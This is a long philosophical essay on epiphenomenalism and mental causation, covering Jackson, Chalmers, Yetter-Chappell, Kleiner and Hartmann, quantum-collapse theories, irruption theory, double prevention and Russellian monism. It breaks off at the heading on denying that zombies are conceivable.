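Epiphenomenalists think that removing a feeling while leaving the brain unchanged would make no difference to what the body does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), Thomas Henry Huxley compared mental events in 1874 to a steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the locomotive's work. William James, who rejected the view, compared them to a traveller's shadow, which does not affect the traveller's steps. Both comparisons understate the view, because a whistle uses up steam and a shadow cools the ground, while an epiphenomenal pain has no physical effects.

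### From dualism to epiphenomenalism

Few people find this view attractive in itself. Those who hold it usually do so because they think pain is non-physical and accept causal closure. A dualist who accepts closure could still say that pain is a second sufficient cause of what people do. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would not satisfy people who insist that pain matters. They believe they would have acted differently without the pain, but if the physical cause was sufficient, they would have acted the same way. This reasoning shows what dualists should think about causes if they accept closure, but it does not support dualism itself.

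Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, noted that even a simple sensation goes with a very complicated combination of nerve processes. Since behaviour also has complicated neural causes, epiphenomenalists can argue that it is more plausible for one complicated process to cause the next than for a simple sensation to cause a complicated process. This gives their view only modest support, because a simple event such as the press of a switch can set off a complicated process that is already in place.

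Most people's first objection to epiphenomenalism is that pain obviously makes them do things. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, replied with an example from Westerns. The image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen, and then the image of John Wayne's head moves the same way. The film and the projector cause both movements, though the first seems to cause the second. Similarly, a brain process might cause both a pain and the cry that follows it. Chalmers adds that people would believe pain causes actions even if epiphenomenalism were true, because they would still notice that certain actions regularly follow certain feelings.

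Jackson's thesis was narrower than Huxley's. It covered only "qualia", the felt qualities of experiences, such as the hurtfulness of a pain. He allowed that mental states might have physical effects through their other properties, and that qualia might affect other mental states. He thought people's awareness of their own qualia suggested that they do. But if the hurtfulness of a burn causes a belief that one is in pain, and the belief causes the words "that hurts", then the hurtfulness has a physical effect, contrary to his thesis. To avoid this, Jackson would have to say that any belief the hurtfulness causes has no physical effects either.

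He also considered the complaint that such qualia explain nothing and fit nowhere in science. He agreed that nobody understands how they fit, but replied that evolution equipped people to understand only what helped them survive. He imagined intelligent sea slugs whose sciences work well on the ocean floor but leave out most of the world. This reply may excuse people's ignorance about qualia, but it would equally excuse ignorance about invisible fairies. Epiphenomenalists say the difference is that people know about their own pains directly. Whether they are entitled to say so is the most serious dispute about their view.

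Jackson later changed his mind. He had believed in non-physical qualia because of his "knowledge argument" that someone could have all the physical information about an experience and still not know what it is like. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he wrote that the argument fails because the redness of people's experiences of red can in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical world.

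David Chalmers argues that consciousness is not physical in the ordinary sense. He treats epiphenomenalism as one of three open options, although many people describe him as an epiphenomenalist. The other two are interactionism and the view that experience, or something that gives rise to it, is the inner nature of physical things. He says that none of the three has an obvious fatal flaw. In a 1996 book he set interactionism aside partly because it seemed to conflict with physics. He later called that argument "much too glib", although he was still not especially inclined to accept interactionism. He considers epiphenomenalism coherent but inelegant, and would accept it if good arguments ruled out the alternatives.

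### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

If pain plays no part in causing the words "that hurts", the speaker's brain would have produced them anyway, so it is unclear why anyone should trust them. Chalmers calls this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, sets it out in steps, which apply to a burn as follows:

1. If epiphenomenalism is true, a burnt person could have had a zombie twin.
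2. The same things happen in the twin's brain, and they cause the same words, "burns feel like this".
3. So the twin has the same belief as the person, formed by the same mechanism.
4. The twin's belief is false and unjustified.
5. If the twin's belief is unjustified and the person's belief came from the same mechanism, the person's belief is unjustified too.
6. So if epiphenomenalism is true, the person is not justified in believing that burns feel like this.
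7. But the person clearly is justified.
8. Therefore, epiphenomenalism is false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, makes the same objection by considering what happens when people attend to their own awareness. Someone can close their eyes, notice that they are aware, and say "I am aware that I am aware". Their awareness seems to have caused the sentence. According to epiphenomenalism, however, the brain process that produced the sentence would have produced it without any awareness. Yudkowsky compares this process to a faulty part of a computer program that stores a conclusion whether or not it is true, and argues that the sentence would be true only by luck. He thinks physicalism and Descartes's interactionism are both better theories because neither needs this luck. His argument therefore counts against epiphenomenalism, but not against every kind of dualism.

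Carroll gives a version of this argument against "passive mentalism", his term for any view on which experience exists but leaves the physics of the brain unchanged. If such a view is true, a zombie Carroll could have written the same article, and zombie philosophers could have defended non-physical experience in the same words. People came to believe in non-physical experience largely because, when they introspected, physics seemed to leave something out. A zombie would report the same thing and would be wrong. Carroll concludes that introspection about experience is unreliable unless thoughts have nothing to do with what happens in the brain. If introspection is unreliable, passive mentalism undermines the main evidence for itself.

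He adds that a person would then be, in effect, a zombie carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff". The zombie could never look inside, because whatever it learned would change its behaviour. Inserting experience as a step between brain and behaviour does not help if the brain state always produces that experience. If physical state P inevitably leads to mental state M, and M inevitably leads to behaviour B, a physicist can predict B from P without considering M.

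### A common cause

The philosopher William Robinson denies that people can know about a pain only if it causes their knowledge. He compares two accounts of how someone comes to speak about a pain:

Interactionism: brain event 1 → pain → brain event 2 → brain event 3 → words

Epiphenomenalism: brain event 1 → pain, and separately brain event 1 → brain event 2 → brain event 3 → words

On both accounts, the pain is not the immediate cause of brain event 3. Interactionists nevertheless think that event 3 can convey knowledge of the pain. Robinson suggests that this is possible because event 3 would not be happening unless the pain had recently occurred. This is also true on the epiphenomenalist account, provided that brain event 1 always produces the pain and nothing else would have produced event 2. A falling barometer can likewise indicate a coming storm without causing it, because low pressure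 causes both.

The comparison also reveals a weakness in the reply. People trust barometers because they have checked them against storms, but Michael Pauen argued in 2006 that epiphenomenalists cannot make the equivalent check. On their view, the laws that connect brain and experience might not have held, so they need evidence that they do. They can point to what they are feeling now, but they cannot safely rely on memories of past feelings, because the brain would have stored the same memories if those feelings had been different or absent. Robinson's condition may well be true, but an epiphenomenalist has little evidence for the laws that make it true.

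Another reply starts from how children learn words such as "red" and "sour". They hear adults use the words around certain objects, and their brains learn to connect the words with the brain events that those objects cause. As long as those brain events also cause a certain kind of sensation, a normal speaker's report will correctly identify that kind. This explains how reports could be accurate if the laws connecting brain and experience hold. But a zombie child would learn the same words in the same way, so the ability to use them correctly is no evidence of sensations.

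### Beliefs that contain experiences

Chalmers replies that causation is the wrong model for knowledge of one's own experience. He thinks that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that having a pain itself justifies the belief that one is in pain. In his view, the experience is part of the belief. Yetter-Chappell compares this with thinking about a song by humming it, as in "what is the name of the song that goes like this?" In a thought such as "burns feel like this", the pain itself supplies the "this". A zombie has no pain, so it cannot have the same belief, and the third step of the paradox is false.

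Robert Kirk objected that this assumes people are in contact with their experiences, which is what epiphenomenalists have to explain. Suppose the brain also produces tiny electrical currents that mirror its activity exactly but have no effect on it. Nobody would know about the currents. An epiphenomenal pain has the same relation to the brain, so it is hard to see why anyone would know about the pain either.

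Yetter-Chappell answers that Kirk's objection combines a dualist account of experience with a physicalist account of the person. If a person is simply a brain, an epiphenomenal pain lies outside that person, as the currents do. Yetter-Chappell argues that dualists should instead treat experiences as parts of the person, and beliefs, desires and acts of noticing as at least partly non-physical. On this view the pain, unlike the currents, is part of the person's mind. It is part of noticing the pain, so nothing has to carry information from one to the other. A zombie has no beliefs, only the brain activity that would have produced beliefs in a conscious person.

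If this is right, the paradox does not refute epiphenomenalism. The reply also answers Carroll's argument about introspection, because a zombie that says the right words has not introspected anything. But it saves the belief by separating it from the words, so the belief that contains the pain does not cause anyone to report it. Yetter-Chappell accepts that the truth of dualism does not cause her to be a dualist, and that epiphenomenalists must give the same explanation as physicalists of why the brain generates thoughts about experience. Her published defence of epiphenomenalism therefore has a complete physical explanation in which no experience plays any part.

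A reader can still judge whether her arguments are valid, as one can check a calculation without knowing who did it. It is harder to treat what people say about their experiences as evidence. Chalmers concedes that an observer might have no better reason to think him conscious than to think his zombie twin conscious. Jackson thought we could still reason from someone's cry back to its cause in the brain, and from there to the pain that the same cause produces. In the same way, a report in *The Times* that Spurs won is good evidence that *The Telegraph* reported it too, although neither paper copies the other, because the match explains both reports. Robinson adds that other people have bodies like ours, so they probably feel pain when something injures them. Both arguments require a reason to think that the same laws connect brain and feeling in everyone, but people can directly check only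 their own feelings.

### Why harmful things feel bad

An old objection is that consciousness must have evolved because it helped animals survive, which it could not have done without affecting their behaviour. Jackson answered that evolution also preserves by-products. Polar bears have heavy coats, and the weight slows them down. Natural selection favoured warm coats, and a warm coat was unavoidably heavy. Experience might likewise be a by-product of useful brain processes. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* takes this possibility seriously for a related reason. Reasoning and learning seem possible without consciousness, so it is difficult to say what consciousness adds to them. (Biologists call a by-product of this kind a spandrel.)

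The polar bear example is a good answer to the question of why animals feel anything, but it doesn't answer James's question of why feelings tend to match what is good or bad for the body. Burning, hunger and suffocation harm the body and feel bad, while eating and resting benefit it and usually feel good. If feelings have no effects, natural selection cannot have arranged this, because an animal that fled from fire in bliss would survive just as well as one that fled in agony. The weight of a warm coat follows from its thickness and material, but on the epiphenomenalist view nothing about a brain process that makes an animal flee implies that the process should hurt.

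Robinson replies that the brain has systems that detect things and a reward system that makes an animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Natural selection can link these, so that food activates the part of the reward system that encourages repetition. He proposes that "pleasure" refers, in any possible world, to whatever conscious effect that activity has, so useful things will cause pleasure. But this seems to answer James by redefining the word. In a world where the activity that encouraged eating felt like a burn, Robinson would have to call that feeling pleasure, and James could still ask why our world is not like that one.

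The match is more surprising if many separate laws connect brain and feeling than if one general law does. If there were ten common kinds of harm and benefit, and a separate law gave each a good or a bad feeling with equal probability, the chance that all ten feelings would be appropriate would be one in 1,024 (2¹⁰). If a single law governed everything the reward system encourages or discourages, the chance would be one in two. Epiphenomenalists therefore have a reason to prefer a few general laws to many specific ones, but they would still have no explanation of why those laws attach pleasure rather than pain to what the reward system encourages.

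Philosophers now call a wider form of this problem "psychophysical harmony". Feelings fit what people say and believe as well as what is good for their bodies. For example, someone who says "I see red" is usually experiencing red. Chalmers admits that on the epiphenomenalist view this looks like "something of a lucky coincidence", since other laws would have produced the same speech with wildly different experiences. An epiphenomenalist might say that the laws we have are the most natural ones, but Chalmers thinks they would need to show this. Yetter-Chappell likewise grants that it may seem bizarre that she would have believed pain is good under different laws.

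Interactionism does not by itself explain why feelings suit the behaviour they cause. The laws linking body and mind might have made burns cause bliss, and bliss cause screaming and flight. People would then behave as they do now, but the feeling would not suit the behaviour. To do better than epiphenomenalists, interactionists have to claim that pain by its nature makes whoever feels it try to escape it, so that no law could have given it the opposite effect. Identity theorists have no separate laws to explain, because they hold that the pain is the same state that causes the flight.

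### A theorem about recorded data

Experiments on consciousness produce records, such as button presses, brain scans and spoken answers. Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that such records can never distinguish between two theories of consciousness if neither theory changes any physical event. Their proof uses these assumptions:

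- A theory obeys closure if it makes no changes to the physical events that natural science explains, predicts or otherwise determines.
- Scientists must store or transmit a result before they can analyse it, and physical events fix what is stored. For example, two copies of a hard disk cannot hold different data unless their magnetic states differ.
- Any theory that applies to an experiment accepts that the events in the recording device occur.
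- Two theories are empirically indistinguishable if they allow exactly the same results in every experiment.

Let P be the set of all physical events that natural science determines, now or in the future. Let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of physical events that two theories are committed to, and let d be the function that gives the data on the recording device, or the range of possible data if physics is partly random. Since the first theory satisfies closure, every event in P₁ is also in P, though perhaps under another description. The events in the recording device are among them, so d(P₁) = d(P). The same reasoning gives d(P₂) = d(P). Therefore d(P₁) = d(P₂), so the two theories allow the same results.

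Suppose one theory links a certain brain process with pain and another links it with a tickle. If both include the same physical account of the process, both predict that the patient will say "that hurts". Introspection does not help us decide between them, because the patient has to report what it reveals, and both theories predict the same report. Kleiner and Hartmann credit Pauen with making a similar point against epiphenomenalism, but think it also applies to the identity theory, functionalism and illusionism. They conclude that closure is an unscientific assumption.

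Kleiner and Hartmann's argument applies only partly to physicalist theories. P is the complete and correct set of physical events, which nobody knows, so a theory meets their condition only if everything it implies about physical events is correct. Actual theories can be wrong about the brain without mentioning anything non-physical. For example, one theory might imply that people report a flash of light only if activity spreads to the front of the brain, while another implies that activity at the back is enough. A recording could refute the first theory. Kleiner and Hartmann accept that experiments can expose such mistakes, so their verdict on existing experiments is too harsh. Their proof concerns the disagreements that would remain after everyone had agreed on the physical events.

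Everything that separates epiphenomenalists from physicalists falls into this category. Functionalists who define pain by its causal role could settle who is in pain by finding out which states play that role. Identity theorists who do not rely on such a definition are in a harder position. Suppose a patient's C-fibres are firing but the patient denies being in pain. One theorist identifies pain with the firing and says the patient has an unnoticed pain. Another identifies pain with the later activity that leads to complaints and says there is no pain. They could agree about what every neuron was doing, so no recording would settle the dispute. They would have to appeal to something else, such as simplicity.

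Kleiner and Hartmann deny that the same difficulty affects temperature. Physicists can test the laws of heat without mentioning molecules, and if they changed their account of how temperature depends on molecules, they would also have to change their statistical description of the molecules. An identity theorist could reply that pain has a similar role in psychology, and that a theory that gave it a different role could no longer explain why people guard wounds and take painkillers. This reply is fairly strong when applied to what pain does, but much weaker when applied to how it feels.

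Kleiner and Hartmann recommend that scientists abandon closure and explain how consciousness changes physical events. Such theories would be easier to test, but that is not evidence that they are true. Physical causes may determine everything people do, even if this means that experiments cannot answer some questions about experience.

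## Views on which experience acts and is not ordinary physics

As Kleiner and Hartmann recommend, some theorists have proposed ways consciousness could change physical events. Their theories imply that matter in a conscious brain sometimes behaves in ways standard physics does not predict. Other opponents of standard physicalism try to give experience a causal role without changing any result a physicist could measure.

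### Consciousness and the collapse of the wave function

In quantum mechanics, a particle has a wave function, which can combine several possible states, such as being here and being there, in a superposition. Until someone measures the particle, its wave function changes smoothly and deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation. When someone measures its position, they find it in one place, and the wave function "collapses" to match. Each possible result has a number called an amplitude, and under the Born rule, the probability of the result is the square of the amplitude's size. If the amplitudes for "here" and "there" are 0.6 and 0.8, the probabilities are 36 and 64 per cent.

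This account does not specify what counts as a measurement. Wigner suggested in 1961 that consciousness is what makes an interaction a measurement, and Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, try to turn his suggestion into a precise theory. They propose that consciousness resists superposition. Suppose an electron in a superposition of two places reaches a detector, and a person looks at the reading. The detector enters a superposition of two readings, which then spreads to the person's eyes and early visual processing. When the superposition reaches the brain activity that goes with conscious experience, the person is about to have two different experiences at once. The whole chain then collapses to a single result, with the probability given by the Born rule.

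A dualist version of this theory adds two laws to physics. One links brain states to experiences, and the other makes experiences resist superposition. This version violates closure as Papineau words it, because the brain needs non-physical help to reach a definite state. A physicalist could instead identify consciousness with a complex physical property that triggers collapse. Chalmers and McQueen, who explore the theory without endorsing it, point out that many physicists dismiss it because it is dualist, while many philosophers dismiss dualism because they think it is incompatible with physics. Someone who accepts both the theory and dualism can resist both objections. But other accounts of quantum mechanics give minds no special role, so, as Carroll notes, the puzzle about measurement is not in itself evidence against physicalism.

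The simplest version fails because consciousness could never change if it could never be in a superposition. Quantum states change by passing through superpositions. Just after a sleeper begins to wake, the wave function is still almost entirely "asleep", with a tiny component of "awake". A collapse at that moment would almost certainly return it to "asleep", and waking would have to start again. This is called the quantum Zeno effect.

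For example, suppose that without collapses the wave function would pass steadily from "asleep" to "awake" over a certain period. If n collapses occur at equal intervals, the last at the end of the period, the chance that the sleeper never wakes is [cos²(90°/n)]ⁿ.

| Number of collapses | Chance of staying asleep throughout |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

If collapse were continuous, nobody would ever wake up, and consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

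Chalmers and McQueen avoid this result by making collapse gradual, using mathematics that the physicist Philip Pearle developed. Pearle compared the process to two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them has everything. The gambler with $60 wins 60 per cent of the time. Similarly, the squared amplitudes in a superposition fluctuate until only one remains, and each outcome occurs as often as the Born rule requires. The more two conscious states differ, the faster a superposition of them collapses. Superpositions of similar states can therefore last long enough for a sleeper to wake. However, this means that people must often be in slight superpositions of experiences, and Chalmers and McQueen concede that it is far from clear what that would be like.

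Physicists could in principle test the theory by looking for interference, the pattern that a superposition produces and a collapse destroys. By 2019 they had found interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, so such molecules do not quickly collapse their own superpositions of position. Quantum computers might provide a more relevant test. To measure how conscious states differ, Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory, which implies that some systems with only two parts are slightly conscious if each part affects the other. If a quantum computer kept such a system in a superposition of two of its supposed conscious states, integrated information theory and rapid collapse could not both be true. Supporters could reply that consciousness requires more integration than the computer had.

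The most direct experiment would be to isolate a person, prepare a superposition of two of their conscious states and look for interference. This may never be possible. Even if it were, an absence of interference would show only that something about people causes collapse, not whether the cause was consciousness or the brain activity that always accompanies it.

Suppose the theory is true and a burnt person's brain is in a superposition of two states, one that goes with pain and one that does not. Consciousness makes the brain settle into one of them. If it settles into the state that goes with pain, the person says "that hurts". But the wave function has already fixed the odds of this. Chalmers and McQueen accept that a "quantum zombie", in which brain activity triggered collapse without any experience, would say the same things just as often. They reply that in our world consciousness is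 still the actual cause. That may be true, but pain then only helps to make the outcome definite, and its hurting does not make the person any more likely to say "that hurts".

### Changing the odds

A dualist who wants pain to do more could hold that it changes the probabilities. The neurophysiologist John Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed a view of this kind in 1992. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026), Beck and Eccles thought that mental units called "psychons" alter the probability that a nerve ending releases its chemical messenger. Eccles believed that the mind could in this way select among outcomes that physics already allows, without adding energy.

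Carroll replies that physics does not leave the probabilities open. The Born rule says that the probability of outcome a is

p(a) = |ψₐ|²,

where ψₐ is the amplitude for a. If the mind affects the result, the rule must instead be something like

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ),

where Mₐ is some mental feature of the situation. This is a new law of nature, not a gap in the old one. To make it a serious theory, its supporters would have to specify what Mₐ is, how it changes over time and what the function f is. Nobody has refuted every such law, since it might make no difference to the unconscious equipment in a physics laboratory. To test one, researchers would have to count quantum events in conscious brains and compare the totals with the Born rule's predictions.

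Chalmers and McQueen briefly consider a similar idea, that the experience of choosing might make intelligent actions more likely than the Born rule predicts. They don't find it especially attractive, because it loses the simplicity of quantum mechanics. But it would at least give experience the kind of influence most people think it has.

### Strong emergence

Strong emergentists think that a sufficiently complex whole, such as a conscious brain, can change what its parts do in ways that the laws governing those parts do not entail. They can hold this view without invoking quantum measurement or souls, but they have to give up the Core Theory's principle that fields interact only locally.

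As Carroll explains in his blog post *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, that principle means the rest of the brain can affect an electron only by changing the fields where the electron is. Under a strongly emergent law, the electron would also respond directly to whether the particles around it formed a conscious brain.

One way to write such a law is to let an electron's mass m and charge q depend on the wider situation S:

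m → m(S), q → q(S).

This would change the speed of chemical reactions in the brain, and so what a person does. It would also seem to violate the conservation of energy and momentum, unless something else made up the difference. Carroll points out that complex parts can respond to their wider circumstances without any such law. For example, bacteria switch genes on and off according to how crowded they are, using internal machinery that detects their surroundings, which an electron lacks. Ellis's examples of context are similar, since learning works by changing synapses.

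Carroll estimates that a brain has fewer than 10⁻⁵ particles per cubic Compton wavelength, which suggests that crowding will not make the Core Theory fail there. Emergentists can reply that they expect new laws where matter is organised in a special way, not where it is tightly packed, and that physicists have never tested the Core Theory inside a living brain. Carroll accepts that collider experiments do not rule out such laws. But this is not a reason to believe in strong emergence. Carroll says there is basically no evidence for it, and that finding some would be the greatest discovery in physics since quantum mechanics, if not ever. A convincing test would have to show that a particle or molecule behaves differently in a conscious brain when all the local physical conditions are the same.

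### Froese's irruption theory

Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, thinks that the mind's influence should appear as unpredictability. Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, starts from three axioms:

1. People's motivations, as such, make a difference to the physical processes behind their behaviour.
2. Nobody can measure how they do so.
3. Those physical processes do not completely determine the behaviour.

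He infers that the more motivated an action is, the less its physical basis determines it. He calls the extra indeterminacy an "irruption" and proposes to measure it by the entropy of brain activity, here meaning an observer's uncertainty about what the activity will be. He cites findings that this entropy is lower than usual in dreamless sleep and higher in psychedelic states.

These findings are weak evidence for irruption theory, because high entropy, like the irregular firing of single neurons, may mean only that brain activity is hard to predict. To support the theory, researchers would need to find more randomness than a complete physical account of the brain implies.

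Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, say that physics leaves room for experience to affect behaviour because quantum events may be undetermined and living things may amplify them. They also insist that a purpose must make a measurable difference that physiology cannot already explain. Ordinary quantum chance does not meet this strict condition. If physics already fixes how much an outcome varies, a motivation can increase the variation only by changing the probabilities. Irruption theory then needs a new law, as Carroll says of other proposals to change the probabilities.

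A further difficulty is that randomness alone would not make a thirsty person go to the tap. Froese answers that the body amplifies tiny irruptions and is organised to respond to them in ways that suit the situation. But then the body's organisation seems to explain why the person goes to the tap rather than the window. The thirst only supplies a disturbance, and a disturbance of the same size from another source might have had the same effect.

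Froese later extended the theory to perception in *Irruption and Absorption* (2024), proposing that measurable differences in the body decrease when matter affects the mind. According to Closer To Truth's *Froese's Irruption Theory*, a summary he approved in February 2026, acting makes physiological activity more variable, while perceiving makes it less variable and helps neurons fire in step. Since people usually perceive and act at the same time, a test would have to predict in advance which effect should be larger. Otherwise, almost any change in variability could count as a trace of the mind. Froese also says that the theory does not explain why consciousness exists.

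Bishop and Nasuto discuss irruption theory sympathetically. They think consciousness depends on the physical organisation of living or similar systems, and that Froese suggests how it might then affect behaviour, especially in moments of choice or creative thought. They leave open whether his mechanism works, as they do for the theories of Eccles and the physicist Roger Penrose. They clarify where Froese expects consciousness to act, but do not answer the objection that his theory must change the probabilities.

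Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig argue in *If Consciousness Is Dynamically Relevant, Artificial Intelligence Isn't Conscious* (2023) that if consciousness changes what physical systems do, present AI systems cannot be conscious. Engineers design and test computer chips to ensure that they move from one state to the next according to a fixed specification. If consciousness made a chip depart from its specification, engineers would treat the departure as a fault and try to prevent it. Consciousness therefore cannot change what a chip does if the chip works as designed. The conclusion does not follow if consciousness exists without altering any physical process, as epiphenomenalists believe. It also depends on how thorough the testing is, although an effect too small for engineers to notice would probably have little influence on what an AI system does.

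### Double prevention

Gibb defends a form of dualism on which mental events do not move matter or change any probabilities. She illustrates it with a rock flying towards a vase. A barrier stands in the way, but someone presses a button that blows up the barrier, and the rock breaks the vase. The button press prevented the barrier from preventing the breakage, so Gibb calls it a "double preventer". It supplied none of the energy that broke the vase. On her theory of causation, the button press enabled the rock to break the vase but did not cause the breakage, because causes act through their powers and the absence of a barrier has no powers.

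Gibb thinks that mental events can enable bodily movements in the same way. Kate wants to keep still, but she has a stronger desire to raise her arm and flick some hair out of her eye. One neuron makes another fire, and the second makes her arm rise. Her desire to keep still would have stopped the second neuron from having this effect, but her desire to raise her arm prevents that:

neuron 1 fires → neuron 2 fires → arm rises

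desire to raise the arm ⊣ desire to keep still ⊣ the step from neuron 2 to the arm

Here ⊣ means "prevents or would prevent". The desire to raise the arm acts only on another mental event, so it does not add energy to the brain or move energy around within it.

Whether this model violates closure depends on how closure is defined. Lowe considered a strong version, which *Recent Work on Mental Causation*, a survey of the debate, calls Closure*. It says that a physical event's immediate causes are all physical, as are their causes, and so on back. The model is consistent with Closure* because the desire is not one of the movement's causes. But the model conflicts with Papineau's principle, which requires physical causes to be sufficient without non-physical help. Gibb says that the second neuron's firing was not enough to raise Kate's arm, because she also had to want to raise it.

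If Kate had wanted only to keep still, however, that desire would have stopped a neuron from moving her arm, and a non-physical event would have interfered with the brain after all. Gibb replies that this never happens. An earlier brain event causes both the neuron's firing and the desire to raise the arm, so whenever the neuron fires, the desire to raise the arm is also present and stops the desire to keep still from blocking it. The desire to keep still has the power to block the neuron, but under the laws of nature it never does.

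This reply makes the model consistent with everything physiologists observe, but also impossible to test, because wherever they look they will find a chain of physical causes with no gap and no missing energy. The survey accepts that science cannot detect the mental event's role. The model also gives Kate's desire a role only because another mental event would otherwise block the neurons that raise her arm. If nothing mental could ever block a neuron, the desire would have nothing to prevent, and the same neurons would raise her arm without it. Gibb shows that closure is harder to establish than many physicalists assume, but the model gives only a weak reason to think that desires matter, since it relies on an obstacle that is always removed before it can have any effect.

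### Russellian monism and panpsychism

Russellian monism takes its name from Bertrand Russell, who argued in the 1920s that physics describes the structure of matter but not its inner nature. Physics describes an electron's mass by how the electron resists acceleration and responds to gravity, and its charge by how it attracts and repels other particles. This describes what an electron does but does not seem to describe what it is, just as the rules of chess describe how a knight moves but not what it is made of. Russellian monists propose that experience, or something from which experience arises, is part of matter's inner nature.

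Many Russellian monists are panpsychists, who think that even things as simple as electrons have some kind of experience. Others think that an electron's inner nature is not itself an experience, but that the inner natures of enough particles can form one when the particles come together in the right way. Neither view requires any change to the equations of physics. When physicists say that a brain process causes the words "that hurts", Russellian monists agree, and add that the pain is part of the inner nature of that process rather than a second cause that competes with it.

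This keeps closure in the sense that matters to a physicist, because the state of the brain and the laws of physics still fix what happens or its probability. It may not keep closure if "physical" means "not fundamentally mental", as Montero and Papineau define it. If electrons are fundamentally mental, as many panpsychists think, then no cause is physical in that sense. Papineau's evidence does not settle this, since physiologists who look for unusual forces would find none whether or not ordinary forces had an experiential nature. For the same reason, no physical experiment could distinguish Russellian monism from ordinary physicalism. A panpsychist could make a testable claim by adding that experience quickly collapses superpositions, but existing interference experiments would refute this claim if it applied to the position, mass or charge of simple particles.

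Critics object that the felt quality of experience still does not explain behaviour. Suppose the inner nature that feels like a burn and the one that feels like a tickle swapped roles, with every equation unchanged. The burnt person would feel a tickle, but would still pull back and say "that hurts". The hurting would then be like the word the soprano sings, present in the cause but irrelevant to the effect. Carroll makes a related complaint about panpsychists who compare experience to electric charge. Particles with opposite charges move in opposite directions in an electric field, so charge affects how they move. If the difference between two kinds of experience does not affect how anything moves, the comparison explains very little.

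Chalmers and McQueen, who use a similar idea to defend consciousness as a cause of collapse, answer that an explanation in terms of structure alone is incomplete. It leaves out whatever has the structure, and this may be the actual cause. That is a good reason to say that experience could be a cause, but it does not show that behaviour depends on how the experience feels. To show that, a Russellian monist would have to argue that the exchange of roles is impossible, perhaps because pain by its nature makes a creature try to escape it. Interactionists need the same claim to explain why feelings suit behaviour, but that claim is hard to apply to an electron, which does not try to escape anything.

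Panpsychists also have to explain how the experiences of countless particles could make up one person's pain, which philosophers call the combination problem. This problem concerns what pain causes as well as how it arises. If the particles' experiences account for everything the brain does, a person's pain has effects only if it is nothing over and above those experiences. If the pain is something further, Kim's exclusion argument applies to it much as it does to a mental property that is distinct from its physical base.

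## Whether physicalism can treat experience as real

Some people are drawn to dualism or panpsychism partly because they think ordinary physicalism leaves no room for experience. They reason that if everything is physical, a burnt hand involves only nerves and chemicals, and nothing really hurts.

Physicalism does not imply that experience is unreal, because a physical explanation can show that something does not exist but doesn't have to. When physicists identified heat with the motion of molecules, they found out what heat is and still accepted that stoves are hot. They did give up caloric, a weightless fluid that many eighteenth-century scientists thought flowed from hot things into cold ones, because nothing in a hot stove was enough like it. Even Chalmers, who thinks that experience is not physical, accepts that if an oracle told people their world was entirely physical, they would conclude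 that experience is physical, not that it does not exist.

There are still reasons to think that pain is harder to identify with something physical than heat was. Papineau describes Chalmers's long-standing view that biologists could explain genes and life because people already thought of these in terms of what they do. A gene is whatever passes on inherited traits, so biologists found genes when they found that stretches of DNA do this. People think of pain, however, mainly by how it feels. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a related point. A physicist can set aside the sensation of heat and study its cause, because a stove can be hot when nobody feels it, but nobody can set aside how pain feels and still be talking about pain.

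### The zombie argument

The best-known attempt to turn this difference into a refutation of physicalism uses zombies. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, states it as follows:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore, consciousness is not physical.

"Conceivable" here means that no amount of reasoning would reveal a contradiction in the description. A largest prime number is not conceivable in this sense, even if someone thinks they can conceive of one, because Euclid's proof shows that the idea leads to a contradiction. Chalmers describes his zombie twin as physically identical to him, but with "all … dark inside", and this description does not seem to contain a contradiction.

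The second premise concerns the strong kind of possibility, which the actual laws of nature do not limit. Water looks like a counterexample, because people before modern chemistry could conceive that water was not H₂O, yet water could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that they were conceiving of something possible but misdescribing it. There could have been a clear, drinkable liquid that was not H₂O, but it would not have been water. He thinks nobody can make the same mistake about consciousness, because anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain.

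The third premise holds because physicalism implies that the physical facts are enough for experience, so no world could have all our physical facts and lack our experiences. Frankish notes that Russellian monists can resist the argument. If physics describes only what particles do, someone who thinks they are conceiving of an exact duplicate of our world may be conceiving of one whose particles behave the same way but have a different inner nature.

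Interactionists cannot use the argument as it stands, because they think people would behave differently without their experiences. Frankish allows them a modified version, set in a world where physical processes do whatever non-physical minds do in ours.

### Mary and the colour red

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument starts from what a person could learn. In the example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes, a brilliant scientist called Mary has to study the world from a black-and-white room, using a black-and-white monitor. She specialises in how the brain processes vision and learns every physical fact about it. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* gives roughly these steps:

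1. If physicalism were true, Mary would have known everything about human colour vision before she left the room.
2. When she leaves, she learns something new, which is what it is like to see colours.
3. Her new knowledge includes knowledge of truths.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

The third premise matters because a person can learn a new skill, such as swimming, without learning a new fact about water. The first premise assumes that if physicalism were true, someone who knew all the physical facts could work out the rest. Frankish thinks the knowledge argument relies on the same intuition as the zombie argument. If Mary cannot deduce what red looks like from the physical facts, reasoning from those facts cannot rule out a zombie.

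### Denying that zombies are conceivable

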